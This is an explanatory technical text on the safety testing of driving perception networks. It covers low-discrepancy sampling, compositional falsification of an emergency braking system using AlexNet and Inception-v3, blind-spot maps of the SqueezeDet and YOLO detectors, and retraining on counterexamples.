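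Rusch and colleagues trained a graph neural network, which passes information between neighbouring points, to move a set of points, such as 64 or 1,000, until their discrepancy is low. The training minimised an averaged form of discrepancy because the star discrepancy takes too long to compute at every step. In two dimensions, for sets of 20 to 1,020 points, the star discrepancy is on average 1.3 times lower than that of the best earlier lattice, which uses the golden ratio, and more than 2.2 times lower than that of Sobol or Halton points. At 21 points it is 0.0606, close to the optimum of 0.0580. On the 32-variable option problem with 1,024 points, after training that emphasised the variables singly, in pairs and in threes, the pricing error is 0.055, compared with 0.290 for Sobol points. But the number of points is fixed in advance, so a tester who stops early loses the benefit.

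Van Huffel and colleagues removed this limit. Their network takes the index of a test and returns a point, as van der Corput's rule does. They first train it to imitate the Sobol sequence and then to lower the discrepancy of every initial stretch at once. Without the first stage, the points collapse into a corner. In four dimensions, the resulting sequence has lower discrepancy than Sobol, Halton and scrambled Sobol at every reported length from 100 to 10,000 points. At 1,000 points, it improves on Sobol by 18% on the averaged star discrepancy and by 41% on a version that treats all corners of the cube alike.

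One of their experiments resembles the search for a failure region, because success depends on finding a small opening. A planning program has to steer a chain of four joints out of a curved tunnel by trying sampled positions. With the narrowest tunnel, the program succeeds in 80.0% of runs with the trained sequence, 68.4% with uniform random points, 67.3% with Halton and 65.6% with Sobol. Sobol does worse than random sampling at nearly every tunnel width, although its points are more evenly spaced. Halton slightly beats the trained sequence at two of the seven widths. Evidently, lower discrepancy does not necessarily produce more hits on a small target.

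In three dimensions, Ait Abderrahim and colleagues went back to the lattice recipe. They tuned only its two fixed multipliers, either for one number of points or for a whole range of sizes:

| Points | Sobol | Tuned for this size | Tuned for sizes up to 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.177 | 0.122 | 0.169 |
| 100 | 0.0606 | 0.0402 | 0.0602 |
| 500 | 0.0152 | 0.0112 | 0.0134 |
| 1,000 | 0.0084 | 0.0066 | 0.0070 |
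| 5,000 | 0.0026 | not run | 0.0021 |

At 1,000 tests, the size-specific version lowers the discrepancy by about a fifth. In the highway example, this would narrow the guaranteed range for the failing share from 5.0–8.3% to 5.4–8.0%. The numbers that work best for 100 points work poorly for 1,000, so a tester has to choose the number of tests first. In four dimensions, the same method did worse than Sobol. Its lowest discrepancy at 64 points is 0.078, compared with 0.054 for Sobol.

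Choosing which measure to optimise needs care in higher dimensions. Clément and colleagues examine the averaged star discrepancy, which is popular because computers can calculate and improve it quickly. By this measure, $n$ copies of the single point (1, 1, …, 1) score better than $n$ random points until $n$ exceeds $(3/2)^d - 1$. In three dimensions this affects only sets of one or two points. In twenty dimensions, a test run that rendered the same extreme scene 3,000 times would count as more even than 3,000 random scenes. They propose a replacement that averages over all corners of the cube and does not favour repeated points.

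## An emergency braking system with AlexNet and Inception-v3

When a network misses a car in an image, whether a crash follows depends on the rest of the vehicle. The radar may still detect the obstacle, or the vehicle may be moving slowly enough to stop in time even if it brakes late. Dreossi and colleagues built their braking study around the difference between a network error and a crash. They first published it in 2017, and a longer version with a second case study appeared in the *Journal of Automated Reasoning* in 2019.

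The highway part of the study tests two image classifiers, networks that name what is in a picture. AlexNet won the main image-recognition contest in 2012, and Google published Inception-v3 in 2015. Both were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They are out of date, so their errors are of historical interest, but the method works with any classifier.

### The braking system and its property

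The vehicle is simulated in Simulink, a program for modelling control systems. It has a four-speed automatic transmission and an emergency braking controller, and it drives towards a stationary car. Its starting speed ranges from 0 to 40 miles per hour and its starting distance from the car ranges from 0 to 60 metres.

A radar measures the distance to the car ahead, but only up to 30 metres. Beyond that, the controller relies on the camera and its classifier. The controller combines speed, distance and the classifier's output into a time to collision and a set of safety indices, which it uses to choose one of four modes. In safe mode it does nothing. In warning mode it alerts the driver to brake. If the driver doesn't, it switches to braking mode and slows the car itself. In the fourth mode, used when a crash is unavoidable, it brakes fully to limit the damage.

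The safety property is that the two cars never touch. In signal temporal logic, the formal language that the study uses, this is

$$G(\neg(dist(t) \le 0)),$$

where $dist(t)$ is the distance at time $t$, the symbol $\neg$ means "not", and $G$ means "at every moment of the run".

The logic also has rules for computing a score from such a formula. At any one moment, the condition "the distance is above 0" scores the distance itself. "Not" reverses the sign of a score, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, and "at every moment" takes the smallest score during the run. If the distance falls from 40 metres to 12 and then to −3, the score is −3, which means that the simulated car has driven 3 metres past the point of impact. (The definition printed in the journal version has the opposite sign for this property, so safe runs would score below zero. The scores that the study reports follow the convention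 used here.)

A tool called Breach uses the score to search for counterexamples. It keeps changing the starting conditions to lower the score until it drops below zero. A run that ends with 2 metres to spare is more promising for the search than one that ends with 20, but a plain pass or fail result would not distinguish them. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes this use of "miss distance" as a common principle in tests of cars and aircraft.

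### Perfect and always-wrong classifiers

Breach can easily search over two numbers, speed and distance, but not over those numbers together with every possible camera picture. The study therefore first removes the pictures from the simulation and replaces the classifier with two extreme substitutes, one that is always right and one that is always wrong. Because there is always a car ahead in this scene, the always-wrong classifier never reports one.

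Suppose the car brakes at a constant 2 metres per second squared as soon as either sensor detects the obstacle, which starts 40 metres ahead. With the perfect substitute classifier, the car starts braking immediately, and with the always-wrong one it starts when the radar detects the obstacle at 30 metres.

| Starting speed | Distance needed to stop | Perfect classifier | Always-wrong classifier |
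|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 20 m | stops 20 m short | stops 10 m short |
| 25 mph | 31 m | stops 9 m short | collides |
| 30 mph | 45 m | collides | collides |

At 20 miles per hour, the radar is enough without the classifier. At 30, even perfect detection comes too late, so an engineer would have to change the brakes or the controller. Of these three speeds, the outcome depends on the classifier only at 25. For a start at 40 metres, it depends on the classifier between about 24.5 and 28.3 miles per hour.

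Dreossi and colleagues call the set of such starting conditions the region of uncertainty. It is $U^+ \setminus U^-$, where $U^+$ is the set of starting conditions that are safe with the perfect classifier and $U^-$ is the set that are safe with the always-wrong one. In the arithmetic example, the region covers about 7% of all combinations of speed and distance in the study's ranges. The study's controller is more complicated, and Dreossi and colleagues draw its region but don't give its size.

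The rest of the method follows from this region:

1. Breach simulates the car with both substitutes and finds the region of uncertainty.
2. A second program, the analyser, works out which pictures correspond to that region. It generates samples of them and runs the real classifier on each.
3. The analyser passes the misclassified pictures back to the full simulation, which checks whether they cause a collision.
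4. If they don't, the testers update the region and repeat the steps until they find a collision or run out of time.

Dreossi and colleagues call this compositional falsification because it splits the search into one for the vehicle and one for the network. The network search takes much less computation because it requires no driving simulation.

The subtraction works only if the always-wrong classifier is the worst case. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia, in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (2018), which retells the study, say only that they expect every start that is safe with an always-wrong classifier to be safe with a perfect one too. This is plausible in the highway scene, since a missed car can only delay the braking. It could fail with a controller that slowed the car down whenever the camera had reported nothing for a long time. A classifier that detected the car now and then would switch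 this precaution off, and the result could be worse than with one that never detected anything.

The borders of the region are also estimates, because Breach finds them by simulating a sample of starting conditions. A proof in place of the simulations would show that $U^-$ is safe whatever network the manufacturer installed. Dreossi and colleagues mention this as future work. Proving safety for the whole range of starting conditions would also require covering the region of uncertainty completely, which sampling does not do.

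### Filling in between 1,000 pictures

The analyser tested the classifiers at 1,000 lattice points in the cube of highway scenes described at the start (lateral position, distance and brightness). It generated a picture for each point and recorded whether the network detected the car.

The analyser interpolates to estimate the results for scenes between the sampled points. It gives each sampled point the value 1 if the network detected the car and 0 if it did not. Suppose that, at one distance and brightness, the network misses a car at position 0.40 and detects it at 0.50. Linear interpolation gives 0.3 at position 0.43 and 0.5 at position 0.45. If values below 0.5 count as misses, the estimated edge of the failure region is at 0.45, though the true edge could be anywhere between 0.40 and 0.50. In three dimensions, the usual method cuts the cube into tetrahedra with sampled points at their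 corners, and averages the four corner values with weights that depend on how close each corner is.

The result is an approximate classifier that takes only the three scene quantities as input, instead of a picture, and runs almost instantly. The algorithm then draws new test points and counts how often the approximation's output differs from the real network's. If they differ too often, it adds more samples and interpolates again.

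Dreossi and colleagues checked the approximation at 300 random points. It disagreed with AlexNet on 26 of them (8.67%) and with Inception-v3 on 52 (17.33%). Because the points were random, the usual formula for sampling error applies, and it gives margins of about ±3 and ±4 percentage points.

These figures measure how well the interpolation copies each network, and they are hard to judge without the networks' own error rates. An approximation that output "car" for every scene would disagree with the network exactly as often as the network misses the car. Dreossi and colleagues report that Inception-v3 classified more of the pictures correctly than AlexNet, but they give no percentage for either. If Inception-v3 missed fewer than 17% of the cars, always answering "car" would have matched it better than the interpolated map did.

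The interpolated map was more useful for showing where the misses lie. The paper took a slice of it at brightness 0.2, a fairly dark picture, and laid it over the photograph of the road. AlexNet tended to detect cars in one of the two lanes, where the lateral position is close to 0 or 1. It missed cars in the middle of the road, and the dark slice showed misses for positions from 0.4 to 0.5. The paper suggests, but did not test, that AlexNet had not seen enough training pictures of cars in the centre of a road.

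Inception-v3 failed differently. It had a single miss, at position 0.1933, distance 0.0244 and brightness 0.4589, among a cluster of correctly classified pictures. Interpolation spreads this miss over every tetrahedron that has the point as a corner, so the size of the apparent failure region depends on how far away the neighbouring samples are. The true region might be tiny or almost as large as the gap between the samples. A tester could find out by generating a few dozen more pictures close to the point.

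### Returning the misread pictures to the simulation

The two searches connect through distance. In every example in the study, the distance coordinate in the cube is the distance in metres divided by 200, so 40 metres becomes 0.2. Dreossi and colleagues set this link by hand.

The classifier can only affect a run when the distance coordinate lies between 0.15 and 0.30, because the radar takes over below 30 metres and no run starts beyond 60 metres. The lattice covered the whole cube, so only about 150 of the 1,000 pictures fell in that range. If the analyser had sampled all 1,000 pictures from this slab, the points there would have been almost seven times as dense.

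The full simulation started at 25 miles per hour and 40 metres, a point chosen from the region of uncertainty. According to the map, AlexNet would miss a car in the middle of the road in a dark picture, so the simulation used the picture generated at (0.5, 0.2, 0.2). The score was −24.60, which means a collision. The table lists this run with the others reported for AlexNet.

| Speed (mph) | Distance (m) | Lateral position in the picture | Score |
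|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 0.5 | −24.60 |
| 27 | 45 | 0.5 | −23.86 |
| 27 | 45 | 1.0 | 9.09 |
| 31 | 56 | 0.5 | −24.38 |
| 31 | 56 | 0.0 | 12.41 |
| 28 | 50 | not given | 9.93 |
| 24 | 35 | not given | 7.40 |
| 25 | 45 | not given | 7.67 |

The two matched pairs are the best evidence in the study. Starting at 27 miles per hour and 45 metres, the car crashes when the picture shows the obstacle in the middle of the road and stops 9 metres short when the obstacle is at the right edge. The pair starting at 31 miles per hour and 56 metres shows the same pattern. Speed and distance are identical within each pair, so the change in the picture must have caused the different outcome.

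The last three runs are harder to interpret. All three start in the region of uncertainty and end without a collision, and the study plots them as "benign" misclassifications, which would mean that the network missed the car and the vehicle stopped anyway. The starting conditions alone don't explain why these runs ended without a crash. At 24 miles per hour and 35 metres, a car that never brakes reaches the obstacle in about 3.3 seconds. The run that ended in a crash started at 25 miles per hour and 40 metres, which allows more time, about 3.6 seconds. Either the pictures differed or the controller switches modes in a way that the time to impact doesn't capture, but the study doesn't include the pictures for these three runs, so it isn't possible to tell which.

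Each run in the table also pairs its starting conditions with a single generated picture. On a real road, the camera would record many frames while the gap closed from 40 metres to 30, and one detection might be enough to trigger the warning. A crash would then require AlexNet to miss the car ahead throughout the approach. The interpolated map could have helped check this, since it also covers the distance axis between 0.15 and 0.20.

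The isolated Inception-v3 miss had no effect on the vehicle. Its distance coordinate of 0.0244 corresponds to 4.88 metres, where the controller uses the radar and ignores the classifier. At that distance the simulated car crashes from any starting speed between 4 and 40 miles per hour, as it does with a perfect classifier. A test of the network alone would have listed this picture as a failure, but classifying it correctly would not prevent any collisions in the simulation.

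Dreossi, Jha and Seshia write that "not all misclassifications are made equal." They show two more pictures that Inception-v3 misclassified. In one, the car ahead is too far away to be a hazard. In the other, the car is slightly on the wrong side of the road and close enough that a collision is possible. They give no score for either picture, so AlexNet is the only network in the highway study for which they report that a misclassified picture led to a simulated crash.

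### Gentler substitutes for the always-wrong classifier

A real classifier is wrong only some of the time, so one that is wrong about every picture is a crude stand-in. Later work also replaces the network, but with something more realistic. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) treats the perception system's output as the true state plus an error, and models only the statistics of the error, in particular missed detections and measurement noise. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) divides the errors into finer categories, including phantom objects, detections that drift away from the true position, and delays. Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath aim for proofs, and replace the network with either a probabilistic or a worst-case abstraction.

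The worst-case version suits a tester who knows nothing about the network. It flags every starting condition where some pattern of errors might cause a crash, including many where only an uninterrupted series of misses would. A probabilistic version can estimate how likely the crash is, but it requires first measuring the network's error rates in the conditions of interest, and its accuracy depends on that measurement.

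*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) gives some idea of how much the rest of the vehicle can compensate for perception errors. In its model, a perception error makes the driving software more likely to fail, but leads to an accident only if the software also fails on the same hazard. Because the model assumes that perception rarely fails, the overall risk depends mostly on how often the driving software fails when it has correct information. This would not hold for a network with a large failure region in common conditions, such as AlexNet with dark pictures of cars in mid-road.

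### What random sampling would probably have found

Dreossi and colleagues do not report how many failures uniform random sampling finds with the same number of pictures, so their study is not evidence that low-discrepancy points found more failures. They used the 300 random points only to check the approximation.

A rough calculation suggests that the choice of sampling method made little difference for AlexNet, because the failure region was large enough for almost any method to find easily. If the band of misses covers a tenth of the lateral positions and a fifth of the brightness range at every distance, it fills 2% of the cube, and the probability that 1,000 random points all miss it is about 2 in a billion. If the band exists only at distances between 30 and 60 metres, it fills 0.3% of the cube, and the probability rises to about 5%. These extents are guesses, because the study gives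 the band only for one brightness.

Finding an isolated failure like Inception-v3's depends more on luck. If the failure region fills 0.1% of the cube, 1,000 random points will all fall outside it more than a third of the time, and a lattice can miss it too if the region lies between its points.

The study also doesn't report how much computation it would take to let Breach search speed, distance, lateral position and brightness together instead of using the compositional method. This search has only four dimensions once the generator is available, because the starting distance also determines how far away the car appears in the picture. The compositional method probably saves many driving simulations, since it simulates the full vehicle only for a few promising pictures, but the study gives no running times or simulation counts to show how many.

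### Cows on the road

The journal version adds a second braking system, in a driving simulator that the online school Udacity built for teaching. The car follows a fixed route, and the emergency braking system controls its speed. The obstacle is a cow. A small eight-layer network classifies the camera image as "cow" or "not cow", and "cow" triggers the brakes. The safety property has the same form as before and requires the distance between the car and the cow to stay above zero.

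Dreossi and colleagues trained this network themselves on 800 road images and validated it on another 200. It reached 95% accuracy on the validation images, so it got about ten wrong.

Its parameter space again has three dimensions. The cow can stand up to 4 metres to either side and turn around its vertical axis, and the strength of the red colour channel can vary. The study sampled this cube once with a Halton sequence and once with a grid. Both plots showed a cluster of misses in the same corner, and one also showed an isolated miss far from the cluster. This agreement makes the cluster more credible, but the study gives no sample sizes or failure counts for either method, so it doesn't show which is better. Comparing the plots with the validation accuracy is more informative. The plots show that many misses occur together, for similar cows, whereas an accuracy of 95% could also mean occasional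 errors spread over all kinds of scene.

This experiment skipped the perfect and always-wrong substitutes and used the misread images directly in the full simulation, which now fed the network a sequence of images as the car moved. The car still hit the cow in most of these runs, which partly answers the doubt about single pictures in the highway study.

Dreossi, Jha and Seshia then tried to repair the cow network. One attempt changed the training loss, the number that training tries to reduce. For each image, the new loss is

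$$\max(0,\ k + \text{confidence in the wrong answer} - \text{confidence in the right answer}).$$

With a negative $k$, small mistakes add no loss, so training mainly discourages confident ones. Accuracy on a set of counterexamples for the original network was 0% with $k = -0.01$ and 89% with $k = -0.1$. The paper describes this result as preliminary and reports that accuracy on the original test images fell.

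The drop is more serious than the paper's wording suggests. With $k = -0.1$, accuracy on the original test images was 50%, the same as chance when half the images contain a cow. This is probably because the formula gives a loss of exactly zero to a network that assigns both answers a confidence of 0.5 for every image, so training would not change such a network any further. The reported log-loss of 0.70 supports this explanation, since a network that always answers 50–50 has a log-loss of 0.69. The high accuracy on counterexamples could then come from a slight general bias towards "cow", if most of the counterexamples were missed cows.

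The other attempt added the misclassified images to the training set and retrained the network for 20 rounds, once with the standard loss and once with the new one. Both versions reached about 92% accuracy on the validation images. When the braking system used these networks and a cow stood in one of the positions that had caused a crash, the car still hit the cow with both versions, but at a lower speed than before. This was apparently because the retrained networks detected the cow earlier and the car began to brake sooner.

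## Blind spots of two car detectors, SqueezeDet and YOLO

AlexNet and Inception-v3 only label a picture. A detector also draws a box around each object it finds and gives each box a confidence score, so a tester can check where the network places a car as well as whether it finds one. In a 2017 workshop paper, Dreossi and colleagues ran SqueezeDet and YOLO on the same 1,000 generated pictures and plotted the results over the road.

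One detector was SqueezeDet, which Wu, Wan and colleagues (2016) designed for use in cars. It takes up less than 8 megabytes and processes 57 pictures a second. The other was YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", a general-purpose detector from the same period. Newer detectors replaced both long ago, so these particular blind spots are now of historical interest.

### One car pasted onto one road

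The generator pasted a picture of a Honda Civic onto a photograph of a country road. One coordinate moved the car sideways between the edges of the road, and another moved it towards the vanishing point, where the edges of the road appear to meet.

The generator also uses the vanishing point to scale the car. Suppose the nearest position is 10 metres from the camera, where the car is 130 pixels wide and its wheels touch the road 120 pixels below the vanishing point. Halfway to the vanishing point in the image, the wheels are 60 pixels below it, so the generator shrinks the car to 65 pixels wide. On a flat road, the car's width and the wheels' distance below the vanishing point both halve when the distance from the camera doubles, so this car is 20 metres away.

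This keeps the pictures plausible, but it also determines how thoroughly the tester covers each distance. If equal steps in the coordinate are equal steps in the picture, half of the 1,000 pictures show a car 10 to 20 metres away, a quarter show one 20 to 40 metres away, and the remaining quarter cover everything beyond 40 metres. In about 30 pictures the car would be less than 4 pixels wide, and a miss there means little. The braking study avoided this uneven coverage by making its coordinate proportional to the distance in metres.

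### Confidence and intersection over union

The generator knows exactly where it put the car, so it can supply the true box. Intersection over union (IOU) compares that box with the predicted one:

$$\text{IOU} = \frac{\text{area that the two boxes share}}{\text{area that they cover together}}.$$

The intersection over union (IOU) of two boxes is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if they do not overlap. Suppose the true box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels and together cover 5,000 + 5,000 − 4,000 = 6,000, so the IOU is 0.67. If the predicted box is also 10 pixels too low, the IOU drops to 3,200/6,800, or 0.47.

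The measure is stricter for small cars. For a car that appears half as large, with a box of 50 by 25 pixels, the sideways error of 20 pixels alone gives an IOU of 0.43.

The network itself outputs the confidence, which Wu and colleagues define in the same way as YOLO: the probability that the box contains an object multiplied by the box's IOU with the true box. During training, the target is the IOU that the box actually achieves if it is assigned to a car, and zero if it contains no object. The confidence is therefore partly a prediction of the IOU, which a test with generated pictures can check. A confidence of 0.9 on a box with an IOU of 0.47 is more dangerous than a low confidence on a box with a low IOU, because the rest of the vehicle could respond to low confidence by relying on another sensor.

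Dreossi and colleagues set no threshold for either measure. If the safety property required both to be at least 0.5, the last example would score −0.03, because the score for two conditions joined by "and" is the smaller of their margins.

### The two maps

The study plotted each picture as a point in three dimensions. The horizontal axes showed the position of the car's centre in the picture, the height showed the IOU, and the colour showed the confidence, with blue for low values. A second version drew the same results directly on the photograph of the road, with marker size showing the IOU.

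SqueezeDet's confidence and IOU were generally high, but it had a blind spot for cars in the middle of the road on the right, shown by a cluster of blue points. YOLO was weak on the far left, and its confidence and IOU both fell as the car moved away. The paper doesn't give failure counts or the sizes of these areas.

YOLO's design may explain part of its weakness with distant cars. According to Wu and colleagues, it divides the picture into a 7 × 7 grid with two boxes per cell, or 98 boxes, while SqueezeDet proposes tens of thousands. Pictures from KITTI, the road photographs on which Wu and colleagues tested SqueezeDet, are 1,242 pixels wide, so each YOLO cell is 177 pixels wide and a distant car fills only a small part of it. The stricter IOU for small cars would lower the curve further. The workshop study tested neither explanation.

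Both networks processed the same pictures, so any difference between them at a given place comes from the networks. If each had processed its own set of random pictures, a tester could not have told whether YOLO was worse at detecting cars on the far left or had received harder pictures there.

Random points would also allow a comparison if both detectors were tested on the same pictures, but even spacing ensures that every part of the road has enough tests to compare them there. If the road is divided into 36 patches, four across and nine deep, and the Halton sequence uses base 2 for the sideways position and base 3 for the depth, then any 36 consecutive points put one test in each patch. After 1,000 tests, every patch has 27 or 28. With random points the average is the same, but the emptiest patch typically has about 17 tests and the fullest about 39.

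The comparison covers only one car on one road, as the paper notes. SqueezeDet's patch could come from something in that photograph, such as a shadow or a stretch of verge behind the pasted car. The tool includes about a dozen backgrounds and car models, so a tester could repeat the 1,000 points with each and keep only the patches that recur. The paper's example space also varies the contrast, but the paper doesn't specify whether contrast varied across the 1,000 pictures. If it did, neighbouring points on the plot may differ in contrast as well as position.

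### Whether random points would have missed the patches

Dreossi and colleagues claim that their sequences reveal clusters and isolated corner cases that are "otherwise difficult to spot with a uniform sampling technique." They did not compare their sequences with random sampling, and the claim is doubtful for clusters. If ten of 1,000 evenly spread points fall in a cluster, the cluster takes up about 1% of the space, and 1,000 random points would have about a 97% chance of putting at least five in it. A cluster that is easy to see with evenly spread points is therefore big enough for random points to find too, although its outline would be more ragged.

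The claim is closer to the truth for isolated cases, but a Halton sequence can miss those as well. *KSOS-BO*, a 2026 paper on optimisation, gives some indirect evidence. It looked for the lowest point of standard mathematical test functions by trying many points and keeping the best, and found that Sobol and uniform points did about equally well.

The missing comparison with random sampling appeared two years later, in a test of a driving network. *Paracosm* (2019), a tool that generates simulated driving scenes, varied a scene with a pedestrian crossing the road and found that Halton points had much better dispersion than random ones and revealed more failures, especially in short runs. The better dispersion is expected. The extra failures are harder to interpret, because even spacing does not raise the average number of failing tests, and with one scene and few tests the difference could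 easily be due to chance.

The paper also wrongly states that low-discrepancy sequences minimise the star discrepancy, when they only make it fall quickly as points are added. For example, the first two points of the base-2 sequence, 1/2 and 1/4, have a star discrepancy of 0.5, while 1/4 and 3/4 have 0.25. *Constructing Optimal L∞ Star Discrepancy Sets* (2023) computes sets with the lowest possible star discrepancy for small numbers of points, and its 21-point set differs from the Sobol set. For larger numbers of points, *Heuristic Approaches to Obtain Low-Discrepancy Point Sets via Subset Selection* (2023) finds sets with a discrepancy 10 to 40% lower than Sobol's.

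### A sampler that looks for the lowest score

A Halton sequence ignores the results of earlier tests. The workshop paper also describes a sampler that uses them, although it reports no results from it. The sampler fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score at every untested point and attaches a standard deviation to each prediction. The model assumes that nearby scenes have similar scores. A function $k(u, u')$, called the kernel, sets how similar. After $t$ tests, the predicted mean and variance at a point $u$ are

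$$\mu_t(u) = k_t(u)\,(K_t + s^2 I)^{-1} y_t, \qquad \sigma_t^2(u) = k(u,u) - k_t(u)\,(K_t + s^2 I)^{-1} k_t(u)^T.$$

Here $y_t$ is the vector of scores so far, $k_t(u)$ is the vector of kernel values between $u$ and the tested points, $K_t$ is the matrix of kernel values among the tested points, $I$ is the identity matrix and $s^2$ is the noise variance.

With a single noise-free test the formulas are easy to follow. Suppose confidences average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.20, and one picture has scored 0.40. If the kernel gives a neighbouring scene a correlation of 0.9 with it, the predicted mean there is 0.80 − 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.44, with a standard deviation of 0.09. For a distant scene with a correlation of 0.1, the mean is 0.76 and the standard deviation is still almost 0.20. (The paper sets the overall average to zero for simplicity. A tester then has to subtract the typical confidence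 from the scores first, because otherwise every untested place would have a predicted confidence near 0 and look like a failure.)

The sampler then tests the point with the smallest lower confidence bound:

$$u_t = \arg\min_{u}\ \mu_{t-1}(u) - \beta_t^{1/2}\,\sigma_{t-1}(u).$$

Suppose one candidate has a predicted mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and another has 0.80 and 0.20. With a factor $\beta_t^{1/2}$ of 2, their bounds are 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60 and 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. The sampler tests the second candidate, although its predicted score is higher, because its true score could be much lower. If the factor were below 2/3, the sampler would choose the first. A small factor keeps the search near the worst scenes found so far, while a large one moves it toward unexplored regions.

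The rule is similar to one that Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) analysed for finding a maximum in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*. They proved that, for many common kernels, the total shortfall compared with always picking the best point grows more slowly than the number of tests. The guarantee depends on the smoothness assumed in the kernel. Such a search would have no falling scores to follow toward Inception-v3's lone miss in the braking study, which was surrounded by correctly classified pictures.

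### When to map and when to search

A search for the minimum can save many tests. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Where World Models Break*, looked for conditions in which world models, networks that predict what will happen after an action, make large errors. They had 12,016 possible conditions and could test 64 of them in each run. Random search found an error above a fixed threshold in 7 of 64 runs, a Gaussian-process search with a confidence bound did so in 26 runs, and their own method, which also tries changing one quantity at a time in the worst conditions so far, did so in 35. In *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), several Gaussian-process searches also improved faster than Sobol sampling, a low-discrepancy method, on the task of tuning a controller that balances a pole on a cart.

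But such a search produces a list of bad cases. It cannot replace the road maps of SqueezeDet and YOLO, because it would test each network at different places, and the two would no longer share the same set of pictures. The share of its tests that fail also doesn't estimate the share of the space where a network fails.

The closest recent comparison on perception models suggests how much a list can leave out. In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, Sorokin, Friedl and colleagues (2026) rendered car interiors with different drivers, luggage, child seats and lighting, and had vision-language models (networks that answer questions about pictures) describe them. Their genetic search altered and recombined the scenes that had produced poor answers. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 60.0% of the scenes from the genetic search led to at least one wrong answer, compared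 with 38.2% of random scenes. For more serious failures, the figures were 15.2% and 1.5%.

They then grouped the failing scenes by visual similarity. In the question-answering task, random sampling and the search both reached every group for the three public models and 95 to 98% of the groups for two BMW prototypes. The search mostly found more failures of the same kinds as random sampling. When the models had to write captions instead, the search reached more kinds of failure (with Gemini, 86% of the groups, compared with 24% for random sampling). But those runs had fewer than 200 tests each, and random sampling produced few failures to group. The study has no low-discrepancy baseline, so we don't know whether evenly spaced scenes would have narrowed the gap.

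Noise can also mislead a search. On a physics task in *CADAQUES* (2026), noise produces a spuriously good result, and the search then runs its remaining tests near it. A search strategy of this kind failed in five of ten runs on that task, while random search failed in one. The danger is smaller for a car pasted onto a photograph than for a simulated drive with random traffic, because detectors usually give the same output for the same picture. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* that a search that only exploits known failures may keep finding duplicates. Their method adds a reward for scenes unlike those already tested. They report that it found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods across four tasks, including vehicle detection in KITTI photographs.

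Testers should map a detector's blind spots on pictures with a pasted car before searching for a single failure. If a picture takes a tenth of a second, 1,000 of them take less than two minutes, so finding the first failure after 60 tests saves little time. Searching first makes sense when each test is a long simulation or a drive on a track, when a single counterexample is enough to stop a release, or when the space has so many quantities that 1,000 points are too sparse to show a region's outline.

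A tester can spread tests evenly first and then add more along the edges of the failure regions. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, did this for a robot arm that picks up objects, running 10,000 Latin hypercube tests and then 10,000 more in the zones where the arm had succeeded 30 to 70% of the time. A model fitted to the results ranked a random failure as riskier than a random success 75.4% of the time after the first stage and 78.0% after both. That is a small gain for twice as many tests, and Kim did not check whether 10,000 more evenly spread tests would have done as well. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) does something similar for a runway detector. It uses a Gaussian process to choose new tests in unexplored areas, at the boundary where the predicted chance of failure is one half, and where failure is likely.

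Testers sometimes use far fewer pictures than any of these methods. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) varies scene factors such as lighting and viewpoint in a fixed pattern. For eight factors with two settings each, the pattern could use 16 pictures instead of all 256 combinations. This can show which factors matter. But if the only settings were the left and right edges of the road and near and far cars, the pattern would include no picture of a car in the middle of the road, where SqueezeDet was weak.

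## A 14-parameter image generator and retraining on its counterexamples

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) counted the failures found by Halton and random points a year before the 2019 *Paracosm* test. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, they ran the SqueezeDet detector on 10,000 pictures from each of several samplers. The Halton sequence produced 287 failures and uniform random sampling produced 103. Halton's apparent advantage is doubtful because evenly spread points should fail about as often as random ones, and other figures in the same paper don't fit the result.

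The comparison of samplers was a side experiment. The main aim was to retrain the detector on the images it had got wrong, and the samplers were different ways of collecting those images.

### The generator and the test

The generator extends the one behind the SqueezeDet and YOLO maps. It has 35 road backgrounds, such as deserts, forests and freeways, and 36 car pictures, some from the front and some from behind. For each road, the user draws a trapezoid where cars may stand and sets the size of a car at its near and far edges. The tool works out the sizes in between. The formula that the study uses to compare two pictures implies this division of the 14 parameters:

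| Parameters | Number | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Road background | 1 | one of 35 |
| Model of each car | 3 | one of 36 |
| Sideways position and distance of each car | 6 | continuous |
| Brightness, sharpness, contrast, colour | 4 | continuous |

A picture can contain one, two or three cars. Dreossi and colleagues list the number of cars among the adjustable quantities but don't explain how it fits into the 14 parameters. In a picture with one car, the models and positions of the other two have no effect, so only eight of the parameters affect the picture.

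A grid is hopeless in this space, since even two values per axis would require 16,384 tests.

The study counts a car as found if a predicted box overlaps the true one with an IOU above 0.5. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that match a real car, and recall is the share of real cars that the detector finds. A picture is a counterexample if either is below 0.75, so its score is the smaller of the two minus 0.75. Each picture has at most three cars, so missing one makes it a counterexample, because recall is then at most 2/3. One false box also makes it a counterexample unless the detector has found three cars, in which case precision is exactly 0.75 and the picture passes.

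### Four samplers

Uniform random sampling and the Halton sequence work as in the earlier sections. The third sampler draws uniformly but requires any two counterexamples to be at least 0.5 apart. The distance between two pictures $\mathbf{m}$ and $\mathbf{m}'$ is

$$d(\mathbf{m}, \mathbf{m}') = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \mathbf{1}[m_i \ne m_i'] + \lVert \mathbf{m}_{5:14} - \mathbf{m}'_{5:14} \rVert.$$

The sum adds 1 for every difference in background or car model, and the second term is the straight-line distance over the ten continuous parameters. If two pictures differ only in the position of one car, by 0.3 sideways and 0.4 in depth, they are 0.5 apart. Two pictures with different backgrounds are at least 1 apart.

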